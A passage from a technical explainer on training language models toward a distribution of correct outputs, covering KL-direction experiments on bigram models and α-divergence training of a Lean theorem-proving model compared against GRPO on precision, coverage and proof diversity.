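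Dymetman also found that training can collapse at large $\lambda$ even when the family contains $P_t$. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate $\lambda$ made the collapse much less severe, so the result depends on the starting model as well as the objective.

Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(P_t\Vert\pi)$ over the bigram models gives the opposite result. The best model has a divergence of 1.02 nats, compared with about 6.3 for the collapsed one, but it passes only 39% of the time. Rejecting its failures reduces the divergence to about 0.08 nats and takes an average of 2.6 draws per output. Rejection from the reference model would be simpler here, since it samples from $P_t$ exactly and takes an average of 2.9 draws. Training is more useful when the reference model rarely passes.

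### Theorem proving in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues tested training toward $P_t$ on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter language model that writes proofs in Lean. They used α-divergences, which approach $\mathrm{KL}(P_t\Vert\pi)$ as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert P_t)$ as $\alpha$ goes to 1. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the divergence is finite even for a model that sometimes fails.

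As with $\mathrm{KL}(P_t\Vert\pi)$, each divergence splits into a penalty for failures and a penalty for the wrong proportions among correct proofs. The first is

$$\frac{1-Z_\pi^{\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a model that fails 10% of the time, this is 0.21 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 100 at $\alpha=0.999$. Training with $\alpha$ near 1 therefore mainly raises the pass rate, while a smaller $\alpha$ gives more importance to the proportions.

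In training, a correct proof earns more reward if the model assigns it a lower probability than $P_t$ does. The calculation requires the reference model's pass rate on each problem, which the researchers estimated from four samples. Using 128 samples brought no clear improvement. The researchers also capped the reward for individual proofs because training was otherwise unstable when $\alpha$ was about 0.5 or lower.

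Each model made 256 attempts at each of 200 held-out problems. Precision is the average success rate of a single attempt, and coverage is the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The table includes several versions of GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described in the section on existence.

| Model | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% |
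| $\alpha=0$ | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| $\alpha=0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| $\alpha=0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| $\alpha=0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO, rewarding success in any of several attempts | 55.9% | 87.5% |

Raising $\alpha$ increased precision but reduced coverage. The model trained by GRPO without a penalty was much better than the original with one attempt, but the original had overtaken it by 16 attempts. Proofs also became less varied as $\alpha$ rose. The entropy of the lemmas the models used was 4.14 before training, 3.87 with $\alpha=0.25$ and 2.54 with $\alpha=0.999$.

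None of these models is close to $P_t$, which would succeed on every attempt. The model with the best coverage still fails 38% of the time. It also covers only four more of the 200 problems than the original model, and two more than the last GRPO version in the table.

The comparison with GRPO does not isolate the effect of the divergence's direction either. GRPO trains toward a tilt only when it has a KL penalty, and otherwise it maximises the pass rate. With $\beta=0.1$, its results are close to those for $\alpha=0$, with 1.1 points less precision and two fewer problems solved. All the results come from one base model and one kind of task.

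Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether a small $\alpha$ preserves variety because it has a different optimum or because training follows a different path. They suggest testing this by starting with a small $\alpha$ and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at a high $\alpha$ throughout, the path would explain at least part of the effect, as it did in Dymetman's experiment.
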